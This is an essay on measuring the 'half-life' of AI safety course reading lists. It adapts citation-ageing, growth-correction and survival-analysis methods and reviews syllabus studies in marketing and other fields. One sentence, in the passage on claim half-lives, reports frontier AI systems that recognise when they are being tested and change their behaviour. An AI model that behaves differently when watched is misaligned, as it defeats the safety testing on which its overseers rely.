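# Measuring how long readings last in AI safety syllabi

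## Courses, reading lists and the idea of a half-life

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the branch that deals with what a system aims at and does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour.

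Many people first learn about AI safety in a short introductory course that consists mostly of existing research papers, blog posts and book chapters, with a few recorded lectures. The organisers revise these reading lists often. A reading that is required one year may be optional the next and gone the year after. The obvious measure of this turnover is the half-life, a term from physics that can mean at least three different things when applied to a syllabus.

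### How the courses work

The usual format is a small discussion group with homework. One example is *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI risks. Participants spend two to three hours a week reading and writing, then join about eight peers and an expert facilitator for a two-hour video call. The course takes six weeks, or six days in an intensive version with the same content.

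A *core reading* is an item that the organisers ask every participant to read, watch or listen to before a session. A *further reading* is an item they list as optional. Courses use different labels ("required", "optional", "optional resource"), but nearly every list has a similar division. The distinction matters for counting because an item can go from core to optional and still be on the list.

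A *version* is a course's reading list as it stood for one dated run, or on the date of one archived copy. Organisers tend to prepare a new version for each run, and the changes can be slight. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by students, was labelled "Spring 2026 Curriculum". For the next run, MIT AI Alignment changed the label to "Summer 2026 Curriculum" and renamed the unit "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" as "Trends & Timelines", but kept the unit's one-line description. Because a new label or unit title is poor evidence that the readings have changed, one has to compare the items themselves.

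### The Cambridge curriculum

The main example below began in Cambridge in 2021. A reading group there discussed technical AI safety papers, but newcomers could not follow and left, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at the university, compiled a curriculum to prepare newcomers. Dewi Erwan ran the programme, which moved online because of the pandemic. About 230 people applied to the second round, and by November 2021 the latest cohort had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

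The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi, one of the people who ran the course, recalls taking four years to reach the front of the field and concluding that others needed a faster way in. The team behind the early rounds founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 and took the course with them. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact has trained over 10,000 people, though that figure covers all its courses, including those on governance and biosecurity.

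In a copy from late 2022, the curriculum has eight weeks of readings and then a project. Participants set aside about two hours a week to prepare, and meet in groups of four to six. The week on goals and misalignment has four core readings, which take 90 minutes at the listed reading times, and twelve further readings. The further readings are optional, but Ngo suggests them as substitutes for people who already know some of the core ones. A reading's place on the core list therefore shows what the organisers ask of a typical participant, but is weak evidence of what any one person read.

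The publishers have marked this copy "ARCHIVED" at the top, with a notice that it is "now obsolete" and remains online only for reference. The notice directs readers to the 2023 curriculum, which has since been replaced too. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* opens with a note that it is the old curriculum, recommended only for people who were already partway through it when the 2024 version came out.

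"Obsolete" is a strong word for a list about a year old, and it doesn't specify what had gone out of date. The organisers may have replaced most of the readings or only a few. The readings may have been too old, wrong, or merely worse than newer explanations of the same ideas. A single half-life figure can easily hide these differences.

### Three things a half-life can mean

In physics, the half-life of a radioactive substance is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so of 1,000 atoms roughly 500 remain after eight days, 250 after sixteen and 125 after twenty-four. If N₀ is the number at the start and T the half-life, the number left after a time t is

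N(t) = N₀ × (1/2)^(t/T)

The formula depends on each atom having the same chance of decaying tomorrow, however long it has already lasted. Without that assumption, we can still say when half of a collection had gone, but we can't infer that half of the remainder will go in the next equal stretch of time. Readings are far fewer than atoms, and they are unlikely to behave like them. They leave in batches when somebody edits the list, and an essay that has survived four revisions may well be less likely to be cut than one added last month.

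The *reading-list half-life*, the meaning closest to the physical one, is the time after which half of a version's core readings are no longer core. An item that moves to the further readings counts as having left the core. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, was core in Ngo's list of November 2021 and a further reading a year later.

People who study citations use "half-life" differently, for the median age of the works that a paper or journal cites. The equivalent for a syllabus is the *median reading age*, the median number of years from the publication of each core reading to the date of the syllabus version. One version is enough to calculate it, even if no reading is ever removed from the list.

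Another quantity is the time a claim stays true, which one might call a *claim half-life*. The phrase "half-life of knowledge" goes back to the economist Fritz Machlup in 1962 and means the time before half of what a field holds to be known has been superseded or shown to be false. The claim half-life is the most interesting of these quantities and the hardest to measure, since somebody has to judge when a claim has failed. One estimate for psychology, from a poll of experts, averaged a little over seven years, with specialties ranging from 3.3 to 19.

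In a 2022 note to the Cambridge curriculum's week on learning from human feedback, Ngo wrote that deliberate deception was likely beyond the agents of the time. Four years later, Casper and colleagues describe frontier systems that recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which they count among the practical obstacles to safety testing. Ngo's claim may have been right about the agents of 2022, but it would mislead a newcomer who read it today as a statement about current systems. Anyone computing a claim half-life would have to decide whether to judge the claim by the systems of 2022 or by today's.

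A hypothetical reading list shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose a course has ten core readings at year 0, and someone tracks them for ten years.

| Reading | Age at year 0 (years) | Leaves the core list at year | Main claim fails at year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Book chapter on machine goals | 10 | 6 | still holds |
| B. Essay on forecasting | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| C. Paper on learning from feedback | 6 | still core | still holds |
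| D. Blog post on risk scenarios | 5 | 5 | still holds |
| E. Survey of open problems | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| F. Paper on AI debate | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| G. Essay on computing power | 3 | still core | 5 |
| H. Paper on interpretability | 2 | 2 | still holds |
| I. Report on a language model | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| J. Introductory lecture | 1 | 2 | still holds |

Five of the ten readings have left the core list by year 2, so the reading-list half-life is two years. The median reading age at year 0 is four years. The fifth claim to fail does so at year 8, so the claim half-life is eight years. One could defend any of these three figures as "the half-life of this syllabus".

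The individual rows show that a reading's time on the syllabus can differ from the time its claims stay correct. The organisers drop the lecture after two years although nothing in it is wrong, perhaps because somebody recorded a clearer one. The essay on computing power stays on the list for the whole decade although its main claim fails halfway through. The organisers might value it as history, or might not have noticed the failure.

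Turnover does not determine the age of the list either. At year 2 the five surviving readings are 12, 8, 7, 6 and 5 years old. If the organisers fill the gaps with five brand-new papers, the median reading age falls to two and a half years. If they choose five twelve-year-old classics instead, it rises to twelve. The retention rate, the share of readings kept, is 50% in both cases. A list that nobody changes has no turnover, but its median age rises by a year every year.

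### Why anyone would measure it

The most practical reason to measure a half-life is to plan revisions. Someone who maintains a list of forty core readings, and knows that about half of them will be dropped within two years, can expect to need about twenty replacements in that time and can set aside the hours to find them. Without a figure, maintainers tend to revise a list only once it is embarrassingly out of date.

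A half-life could also help people who borrow a course, because an adapted copy does not update when the original changes and its users would like to know how long they can wait before revising it. BlueDot Impact lets local groups run their own versions of its courses and offers them its discussion documents and almost all its software. Groups were already adapting the Cambridge list before that. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which credits the Cambridge syllabus as its source, requires the essay *Three impacts of machine intelligence* in its first week, whereas Ngo's late-2022 version lists it as a further reading.

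The usual rule of thumb is to judge readings by their age. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety* warns that some of the introductions it recommends are over five years old and could use an update, giving the example of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has little on modern deep learning. That complaint is fair for the book as a whole, but going by age alone would have meant wrongly dropping its seventh chapter, on why very different goals could lead an AI to seek power and resources. Ngo kept that chapter as a core reading both in November 2021 and in late 2022, when the book was eight years old.

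The remaining reason concerns the field more than any one course. If researchers are settling on a common core of texts that every newcomer should know, turnover ought to fall as the lists mature. MATS, a programme in which new researchers work with mentors, offers hints of such a core. It has compiled what it describes as core literature for AI safety strategy, though its compilers say they are not confident the list is the best possible version. It also expects its average participant to have completed the alignment course that grew out of Ngo's curriculum. But turnover could also fall because organisers have no time to edit their lists, and low turnover in one course doesn't show whether other courses assign the same texts. Evidence for a common core therefore needs to show both persistence within a course and overlap between courses.

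### What researchers have published

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that measures the half-life of AI safety reading lists in any of these senses. The nearest survey is by Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, who reviewed public syllabi and course pages from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and other universities, along with BlueDot's courses. They found that the university courses repeatedly combined machine-learning basics, safety concepts and practice in evaluation. This is some evidence that courses agree on topics, but not that they agree on readings, since two courses can both spend a week on interpretability without sharing a single paper. Phan and colleagues also compare the courses at only one point in time, and they call their scan illustrative rather than exhaustive.

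*How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026), a review of American computing syllabi, has a larger sample of 83 courses that include AI ethics. It records which topics they cover and in what depth. Most of the courses give the subject one or two sessions. The review also does not compare earlier and later lists.

*Designing a Hardware Reverse Engineering Course* (2026) follows one course through time, which no study in AI safety does. It covers nine iterations of a university course on taking chips apart to learn how they work, from winter 2017/18 to winter 2024/25. Two researchers went through the archived slides and project materials and drew up timelines of the main changes. The six people who had taught the course then wrote down why the changes had happened, which produced 78 responses, 30 of them about content. An AI safety course would need a similar study, and the recorded reasons add information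 that a count of readings lacks. But the results are timelines and themes, which can't be used to calculate a half-life.

The counts of AI safety readings in the later sections are therefore original. They come from archived copies of public lists and follow counting rules set in advance. The numbers are small, and when a list has only a few dozen core readings, a handful of editorial decisions can move the result by several percentage points.

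## How citation studies measure the ageing of knowledge

To measure how long readings last, we can borrow from library science, where researchers have studied the ageing of publications for about a century. They mostly count citations, because every reference list is a dated record of what an author found useful. *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz, 2022) traces the idea of *obsolescence*, a decline in the use of publications as they get older, to a 1927 paper by Gross and Gross.

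Citation studies first measured ageing to help libraries with full shelves decide which old journals to discard, based on how soon readers would stop asking for them.

### Burton and Kebler's half-life

Burton and Kebler (1960), a librarian and a physicist, made the term "half-life" popular in this field with their paper *The “half‐life” of some scientific and technical literatures*. They compared the obsolescence of scientific literature with radioactive decay, and hoped the comparison would help libraries predict how long their collections would stay in use.

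They saw that the comparison with radioactive decay was imperfect, because an old paper doesn't disintegrate as an atom does; people just use it less. For a literature, "half-life" therefore had to mean half of the active life. Line (1970) explains in *The 'half-life' of periodical literature* that people commonly understood this as the time during which half of the literature now in use was published.

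In practice, the half-life of a field's literature is the median age of the works cited in it. If researchers in a field cite 1,000 works this year and the 500th newest appeared seven years ago, the half-life is seven years. This calculation doesn't track how the use of any work declines over time.

*Unfounded attribution of the "half‐life" index‐number of literature obsolescence* (Száva‐Kováts, 2002) documents that Burton and Kebler were not the first to use the term "half-life". It also documents that they granted the idea only "some validity" and argued that the two kinds of half-life differ in nature. In a 1961 article, Burton proposed replacing the term with "median age", but later writers overlooked the article and kept using "half-life".

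### Looking back and following forward

Researchers use citations to study ageing in two ways. In a *synchronous* study, they take the papers published in one year and record the ages of the works those papers cite. In a *diachronous* study, they take the papers published in one year and count the citations each receives in every later year.

Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz looked back from 2019 at the references in papers from ten highly cited journals in each of eight subfields. Their sample contained 22,559 papers and 872,442 references.

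| Subfield | Median age of references (years) | Mean age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic engineering | 5 | 7.9 |
| General chemistry | 5 | 9.0 |
| General medicine | 6 | 8.6 |
| Cell biology | 7 | 9.6 |
| Library and information sciences | 8 | 11.5 |
| Economics and econometrics | 9 | 12.7 |
| General physics and astronomy | 9 | 14.1 |
| History | 13 | 21.7 |

The mean is well above the median in every subfield because a few very old works raise it. More than 41% of the references in history are over twenty years old, compared with 8% in electrical engineering. Some studies report the median and others the mean, so their figures for the same field can differ by several years even when their data agree.

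In *Scientometric engineering*, Okamura (2021) followed papers forward, using citation data on about 1.6 million arXiv preprints posted between 1991 and 2019. On average, citations to a paper climb for a few years to a peak and then fall towards a low level. Citations to computer science papers grew dramatically and then fell quickly, a pattern that Okamura says earlier studies missed because they relied on journal papers. About 77% of the computer science preprints had no DOI, the identifier that normally comes with formal publication. This matters for AI safety because its reading lists also include blog posts, which a database of journals would leave out.

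Line (1974), in *Does physics literature obsolesce?*, thought the forward design much more reliable. A synchronous study, which looks back, has to allow for the different amounts of literature that exist from different dates, and this is hard to do precisely. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz point out that other researchers have found similar results with both designs and prefer looking back. Growth also affects the forward design, but in the opposite direction. If more papers appear every year, an old paper has more chances to be cited, so its decline looks slower.

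### How growth imitates decay

The trouble with looking back is that references would be mostly recent even if no paper ever became less useful. Ghaffari and Wilson (2023), in *A Model for Reference List Length of Scholarly Articles*, show this with a simple model. Let P(t) be the number of papers that exist at time t, and suppose that a new paper cites each of them with the same probability q, whatever its age. The expected length of the reference list is then qP(t). Of these references, qP(t − a) are to papers at least a years old, because P(t − a) papers already existed a years ago. The share of references that are at least a years old is

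P(t − a) / P(t)

The probability q has dropped out. Now suppose that the literature grows exponentially at a rate g, so that P(t) = P₀e^(gt). The share becomes e^(−ga). To find the median age m, set the share equal to one half:

e^(−gm) = 1/2, so m = ln 2 / g

The time d in which the literature doubles satisfies e^(gd) = 2, so d = ln 2 / g as well. The median age of the references therefore equals the doubling time of the literature, even though nothing in the model becomes obsolete.

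Suppose a field has 1,000 papers at the end of 2005 and the total doubles every five years, reaching 8,000 at the end of 2020. An author writing then picks forty of them at random. On average, twenty will come from 2016 to 2020, ten from 2011 to 2015, five from 2006 to 2010 and five from earlier. The list looks as if it had decayed with a half-life of five years, even though the author had no preference for new work.

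In this example, every paper has a 1 in 200 chance of being cited regardless of its age, even though only one reference in eight on the list is more than fifteen years old. Ghaffari and Wilson call it a mistake in conditional probability to conclude from such a list that authors neglect old papers. Measuring neglect requires the chance that an old paper is cited, whereas a reference list gives the chance that a cited paper is old.

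Real literatures grow fast enough for this to matter. Okamura reports that researchers posted 30,601 papers on arXiv in 2000 and 155,866 in 2019, a growth rate of about 8.6% a year, which doubles the number about every eight years. A literature that had always grown at that rate would have a median reference age of about eight years even if its papers never became obsolete. That is within the range of medians that Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz found in journals.

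Line proposed in 1970 to correct the "apparent" half-life for growth. The idea is easiest to see if interest in a paper also declines exponentially, at a rate k. The references then thin out with age at the combined rate g + k, so their median age is ln 2 / (g + k). If H is the apparent half-life, D the doubling time of the literature and R the real half-life of interest in a paper, then

1/H = 1/D + 1/R

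Suppose the median reference is five years old. If the literature doubles every ten years, the real half-life is ten years. If it doubles every six years, the real half-life is thirty years. If it doubles every five years, there is no decline in interest, and if it doubles every four, the equation balances only if papers become more attractive as they age.

A modest error in the growth rate can thus change the answer completely. Brookes (1970), in *The Growth, Utility, and Obsolescence of Scientific Periodical Literature*, considered the sampling errors and judged Line's technique questionable and impractical. Sandison (1971), in *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence*, found that the half-life fails a simple test of suitability unless one corrects for growth, and he recommended measuring use per item instead.

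Line and Sandison (1975), in *Practical Interpretation of Citation and Library Use Studies*, illustrate that recommendation with journal volumes. If readers consult the 1970 volume of a journal twice as often as the 1950 volume, but the 1970 volume is twice as thick, both get the same use for the shelf space they take up. A reanalysis of the use of physics journals in one library had adjusted for the journals' growth in size and found no sign of obsolescence except in the very latest issues. Line and Sandison therefore considered it "extremely dangerous" to say that physics literature has a half-life of four years.

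Ghaffari and Wilson tested one prediction of a model without obsolescence, that reference lists should lengthen in proportion to the total number of papers. In articles from 2006 to 2016 in chemistry, mathematics, economics and oncology, they found that a straight line accounted for between 89% and 99% of the variation in average list length. This supports the model only indirectly, because it concerns the length of the lists and not the ages of the works on them. The prediction also failed for most of the twentieth century, when the number of papers grew exponentially but reference lists grew much more slowly, perhaps because authors without electronic search could not find everything relevant.

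The result about ages is more robust. An author who picks any fixed number of works at random gets the same expected mix of ages as one whose list grows with the field. The derivation therefore also applies to a syllabus with a fixed number of places, at least as a baseline for an editor who has no preference for new work.

### What the large counts found

Most of the large studies look back, so growth affects their results. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) covers the most journals, with figures for 13,455 of them from a commercial database for 1997 to 2013. A journal's *cited half-life* is the median age of its articles that other papers cited in a given year. Its *citing half-life* is the median age of the references it prints.

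The average cited half-life, weighted towards journals that published more, was 6.5 years and rose by 0.13 years annually. Davis and Cochran then looked only at the 4,937 journals with unbroken data, so that new journals could not cause the trend. The half-life rose in 209 of 229 subject categories, and most of the exceptions were in chemistry and engineering. Artificial intelligence journals had an average half-life of 6.91 years, which rose by 0.10 years annually.

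The database did not give exact values above ten years, which affected about 17.5% of the observations. Davis and Cochran entered these as eleven years, so their averages are too low for fields that cite a lot of old work. Leaving these observations out hardly changed the trend.

A half-life can rise because knowledge lasts longer, or because the literature is growing more slowly and there are fewer new papers to cite instead of old ones. Davis and Cochran mention another possibility, a shift in funding towards applied and incremental research, which has to cite older fundamental work. They doubt that online search fully explains the increase, because the increase goes back to the 1960s.

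Chow, Tateishi and colleagues wrote *Does knowledge have a half-life?* (2023) after a peer reviewer called an article from 2005 "old" and asked for something more recent. They sampled up to five research articles from the first suitable issue of each year, from 1996 to 2020, in five medical journals and three general science journals. They counted only the references in introductions and discussions, because those in the methods often concern software and techniques. This left 17,895 references from 726 articles.

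The references were 7.5 years old on average, and about three-quarters of them were less than ten years old. The average age rose by 0.055 years a year, although Chow and colleagues had predicted that citations of older work would become rarer. They consider the increase too small to matter in practice. The rise came from the medical journals, while the average age in the science journals fell slightly.

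Chow and colleagues conclude from the scarcity of old references that a "knowledge half-life" exists, but their data don't show this. In a literature that doubles every five years, choosing references at random would make 75% of them less than ten years old. The paper mentions the growth of the literature as a possible reason, along with limited access to old papers and prejudice against them, but the study's design can't separate these causes.

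The results for AI are different after about 2015. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) examined citations from 1980 to 2023, using a database of about 240 million papers in twenty fields. To keep the computation manageable, the study sampled 1% of the papers in each field, with a minimum of 30,000. Natural language processing, the branch of computer science behind today's chatbots, had the youngest references, with a mean age of 9.44 years. The mean was 9.63 years in machine learning and 14.90 in history.

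Researchers in language processing cited more and more old work until 2015, which fits the rise Davis and Cochran found in AI journals up to 2013. The share of citations to works more than ten years old then fell by 12.8% from its peak in language processing and by 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average fall of 2.2% across the twenty fields. Wahle and colleagues sometimes describe the first two figures as falls in citation age, which is a different quantity, so the direction and the ranking of the fields are more reliable than the exact percentages.

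Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found an even larger change. They studied about 300,000 preprints in fifteen fields, and in the AI subfields the average age of references fell from over twelve years in 2013 to under seven in 2022. They attribute this to new knowledge arriving at ever shorter intervals, and see no special bias among NLP researchers.

Wahle and colleagues disagree that growth explains the trend. They divided the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers and still found a fall of 10.4% in language processing. This test is weak because it controls for the literature's size rather than its growth rate. In the random-choice model, the average age of references stays constant when a literature grows at a steady rate, however large it becomes. Dividing by a rising number should also make a decline steeper, yet the adjusted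 fall is smaller than the original one.

The same model can be used to estimate roughly how much acceleration Nguyen and Eger's explanation requires. If the literature grows exponentially at rate g, the mean age of randomly chosen references is 1/g. For growth alone to lower the mean from twelve years to seven, the growth rate would have to rise from about 8% a year to about 14%, and references would take some time to adjust to the new rate. If growth accelerated less than that, authors' habits would have to explain part of the change.

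Wahle and colleagues also asked whether researchers in language processing keep citing the same older papers. Among papers from 2000 to 2010, those cited most in one later period tended to be highly cited in the next, while the ranks of less-cited papers changed more. A field can therefore have a fairly stable set of well-known works while the average age of its references is falling.

### Whether findings stay true

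Medical researchers have separately checked whether published claims still hold. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis from studies published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, 60% of the conclusions were still true, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false, and the half-life of truth was 45 years.

In a follow-up, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010), Poynard, Thabut and colleagues describe how they reached these verdicts. They copied one main conclusion from each abstract and updated old-fashioned terms. Six liver specialists then read the conclusions in random order, without knowing the date, authors, journal or type of study. Each marked every conclusion as still true, obsolete but not false, or false. Three of the six votes were normally enough to decide, with rules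 for ties.

To get a half-life from the verdicts, the study used *survival analysis*, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as the death of a patient or the failure of a machine. Many conclusions had not failed by the end of the study. A conclusion from 1995 that was still true in 2000 had lasted at least five years, but nobody could know how much longer it would last. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The Kaplan–Meier method counts this conclusion among those at risk of failing until age five and leaves it out after that. At each age when some conclusions fail, the method calculates the fraction of those at risk that survived, and it multiplies these fractions together. The half-life is the age at which the product drops to one half.

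Critics noticed a flaw in the original calculation. It treated every failed conclusion as true until the specialists judged it false in 2000, so a conclusion from 1950 that had failed by 1960 counted as true for fifty years. For the follow-up, Poynard and colleagues estimated the year each failed conclusion had become false or obsolete. They still reported a half-life of 45 years, with 85% of conclusions surviving for twenty years and 52% for forty.

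Another reason to be careful with the 45-year half-life is that only three of the 285 true conclusions lost that status when the specialists reviewed their verdicts in 2009. At a constant rate of decay with that half-life, about 37 should have failed in nine years. The survival figures suggest that the rate may not be constant. Poynard and colleagues had also asked the specialists to amend the earlier verdicts where necessary, which probably made them slower to change their minds than a fresh assessment would have.

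Contrary to expectation, conclusions from high-quality studies lasted no longer than those from low-quality ones. Of the conclusions from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, 57% survived for twenty years, compared with 85% for randomised trials and 87% for studies without randomisation. Among the randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for fifty years, compared with 14% of positive ones.

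Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, applied survival analysis to systematic reviews, a shorter-lived kind of document. These reviews summarise all the trials on a medical question, so new trials can make them out of date. The researchers took 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 and looked for signals that each needed an update. Some signals were quantitative, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance, or an effect that changed in size by at least half. They also looked for qualitative signals, such as news of a harm, in sources that included newer meta-analyses, clinical guidelines, major textbooks and large or prominent new trials.

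The median review lasted 5.5 years before a signal appeared. A signal appeared in less than two years for 23% of the reviews, and before publication for 7%. Reviews of cardiovascular topics went out of date faster than others. Shojania and colleagues list as a limitation that they made these judgments without specialists in each topic.

The estimates of 45 years and 5.5 years differ largely because the studies timed different events. Poynard and colleagues measured how long it took for a conclusion to become false or obsolete, whereas Shojania and colleagues measured how long it took for evidence to appear that would justify an update. A review can need a new estimate of how well a drug works even though its main conclusion, that the drug works, remains correct. Similarly, an AI safety essay whose examples all come from old systems may need an update long before anybody refutes its argument.

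### Disuse is not obsolescence

In *Progress in Documentation* (1974), Line and Sandison complained that writers on obsolescence very rarely defined it and often took its validity and practical value for granted. Ghaffari and Wilson renewed the criticism almost fifty years later. They credit Line and Sandison with distinguishing the obsolescence of documents from that of knowledge, and find much of the later literature confused about the distinction.

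People can stop using a document because its contents have become common knowledge. Davis and Cochran describe this as "obliteration by incorporation", the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that a contribution can become so much a part of its field that nobody thinks to cite the source. Ghaffari and Wilson give the example of Newton, whose works now receive very few citations. Judged by citation counts, Newton's mechanics would be among the most obsolete knowledge in physics.

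Researchers may also keep citing a claim after it has been contradicted. In 1993, two influential studies suggested that vitamin E had major benefits for the heart, but large randomised trials later contradicted them. *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* (2007) examines how later papers continued to defend the claimed benefits. A citation count would have missed this problem because it counts mistaken citations the same as correct ones.

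Even a review's removal from a collection can have little to do with whether its findings are true. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed the reviews in the Cochrane Library, a large medical collection, through their updates and withdrawals. They define a withdrawal as a removal for editorial or procedural reasons, so a withdrawn review should not be treated as refuted.

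Ghaffari and Wilson question whether research on obsolescence is still of much practical use. Librarians needed it when shelf space was short, but electronic storage makes it easy to keep papers that hardly anybody reads. They also say it is unclear whether the obsolescence of knowledge is, or ever was, a major problem.

The argument about storage fails for a syllabus. Space on a course is limited, as it was on a 1970s library shelf, because participants have only so many hours a week, about two in the Cambridge curriculum. An organiser who adds a new core reading usually has to remove another, however cheap it is to keep the old one online. The distinction between documents and knowledge matters more on a crowded syllabus, because organisers have to remove good readings as well as bad ones.

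### Carrying the methods over to a syllabus

The median reading age applies the backward-looking method to syllabi, and growth in the literature distorts it in the same way. If the number of suitable texts doubles every three years, a random selection of them would have a median age of about three years. Correcting for this growth would require a count of every text that could have been listed, including blog posts and lecture recordings, and no database has one.

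The small number of readings is a further difficulty. Wahle and colleagues had tens of thousands of papers, so the 95% confidence interval for their mean citation age in language processing was only 0.14 years either side. If an editor draws forty readings at random from a pool with a median age of four years, and the ages follow the exponential pattern above, the median of the list has a standard error of about 0.9 years. Two editors with identical tastes could easily produce lists whose medians differ by a year. This uncertainty applies only when the median is used as evidence about the field, not when it describes the list itself.

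Citation studies also average over thousands of authors who mostly choose their references separately. A syllabus may have one editor, whose arrival or departure can change half of the list. If the editor drops the week on forecasting, its four readings all go at once, so their removal does not reflect four independent judgments that the texts had aged.

Following readings forward suits a syllabus better. This method takes the core readings of one version and counts how many are still core in each later version. The starting set is fixed, so there is no need to know how many other texts existed when the editor chose it. Growth in the literature still has some influence, because a larger supply of new texts gives the editor more reasons to replace an old one. Turnover also depends on the number of places. If a course goes from forty core readings to thirty, at least ten have to leave, so turnover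 will be at least 25% regardless of the editor's opinion of them.

A place on a list also carries less information than a citation count. A paper's citations can decline over twenty years, and each year's total shows how far they have fallen. A core reading is either on the list or off it, so its usefulness may fall for years with no visible effect until a revision removes it.

Survival analysis can handle readings that are still on the list when the data end by treating them as censored, like the conclusions still judged true in Poynard's study. A survival curve for readings also needs care with dates, because two versions of a syllabus a year apart show that a reading was removed between them but not when. The curve would track only removal from the list. To estimate the half-life of claims, researchers would have to extract each reading's main claim and have a panel of experts judge it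 blind, as Poynard and colleagues did.

Line and Sandison advised measuring use against shelf space, and the equivalent for a syllabus is reading time. A ten-minute blog post and an hour-long book chapter each count as one reading, but the chapter takes six times as long. Weighting each item by its reading time would show how much of the workload had changed, which may be more useful to an organiser than the number of titles, but a single long item could dominate the result.

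Syllabi also have different readers from the research papers covered by citation studies. Griffith, Servi and colleagues (1979) found in *The Aging of Scientific Literature* that ageing depends on the user as well as the material, so the same journal can age at very different rates in different communities. Researchers cite a paper to support a new result, whereas newcomers to AI safety need an explanation they can follow. An old essay with a clear argument may therefore stay on a syllabus long after researchers have stopped citing it, and an important new paper may never be included because it is too hard for beginners.

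## What studies of syllabi in other fields have found

Several researchers have studied syllabi directly instead of inferring from citations what teachers assign. Some counted the readings on each list, and others compared the wording of whole syllabi with that of research articles.

### Reading lists in marketing

The study most similar to a count of AI safety readings examined doctoral seminars in marketing. For *Assessing Marketing Literature* (2004), Joswick, Bauerly and Johnson wrote in spring 2001 to the 101 universities that offered marketing doctorates and asked for current or recent syllabi. Forty universities sent 108 usable syllabi, which contained 7,254 references to required or recommended readings.

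The researchers used databases to complete unclear references and recorded the format of each item. They defined an item's age as the year of the seminar minus the year of publication. They counted an article once per university, even if several seminars there assigned it, but counted a whole book every time it appeared.

Journal articles made up about 87% of the readings and books about 11%. Most of the rest were unpublished working papers. There were 97 of these, and the professor teaching the seminar had written 38 of them. Only one reading was a website.

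The median article was eight years old and the mean was 10.3, but the most common age was one year. About a tenth of the articles dated from before 1980. Books were older, with a mean age of 16.5 years and apparently a median of twelve, although the paper labels both figures means. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz found medians close to the one for articles when they looked at references in research papers, eight years in library science and nine in economics. The comparison is loose because those papers date from 2019.

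The programmes' reading lists overlapped little. They listed 3,423 different articles, of which 2,188 (64%) appeared at only one institution. Joswick and colleagues report 35%, which is the share of all article references, counting an article each time it is listed. The most popular article appeared at 14 of the 40 institutions.

Their table of how many institutions assigned each article can also be used to estimate the overlap between programmes. An article assigned at n institutions is shared by n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. Summing this over all articles gives 7,184 overlaps across 780 pairs of institutions, or about nine shared articles per pair. The average institution listed 157 articles, so two programmes shared about 6% of their lists on average.

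Some of this disagreement comes from the sample. The seminars ranged from consumer behaviour to multivariate statistics, and one university might send a single syllabus while another sent five. A statistics seminar and a consumer behaviour seminar would share few readings in any field. Joswick and colleagues report that the disagreement persisted among seminars on the same topic, but they give no figures. The programmes agreed much more about which journals to use, with five journals supplying two-thirds of the article references.

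Joswick and colleagues suggest that professors' own approaches explain much of the variation between reading lists. They also suggest that marketing might still be a young science, and that common texts would emerge as it matured. Some people hope the same for AI safety, but lists from a single period can't test this idea. It is also unclear how long to wait, since the paper describes marketing as having spent the past century defining itself.

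Turnover can't be calculated from the study either, because the researchers treated a professor's syllabi for the same seminar in consecutive terms or years as one. This avoided counting the same readings twice, but it also removed the comparison needed to calculate a retention rate.

### Measuring content by its words

Counting readings reveals little about a course built around one textbook, because the lectures may be far more current than the book. Biasi and Ma (2022) avoided this problem in *The Education-Innovation Gap* by analysing the text of the syllabus itself. They compared 1.7 million syllabi, from American courses taught between 1998 and 2018, with 20 million articles from leading journals. The syllabi came from Open Syllabus, a non-profit that collects them mostly from public university websites.

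The method starts from a dictionary of every term that the authors of those articles had used as a keyword. For each syllabus and each article, Biasi and Ma count how often each dictionary term appears and divide by the total number of dictionary terms in the document. They then multiply this frequency by a weight. If N documents came out before the one in question, and n of them contain the term, the weight is

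ln(N / n)

The rarer a term is in earlier documents, the larger its weight, and a term found in nearly all of them has a weight close to zero. Only earlier documents count because words become common over time. "Machine learning" is common now, but it was a distinctive phrase when Andrew Ng taught one of the first courses devoted to it at Stanford in the early 2000s. A weight based on today's documents would understate how new that course was.

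Each document is now a list of numbers, one per term. To compare two such lists, A and B, Biasi and Ma use *cosine similarity*:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each length in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. The result is 1 if the documents use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common.

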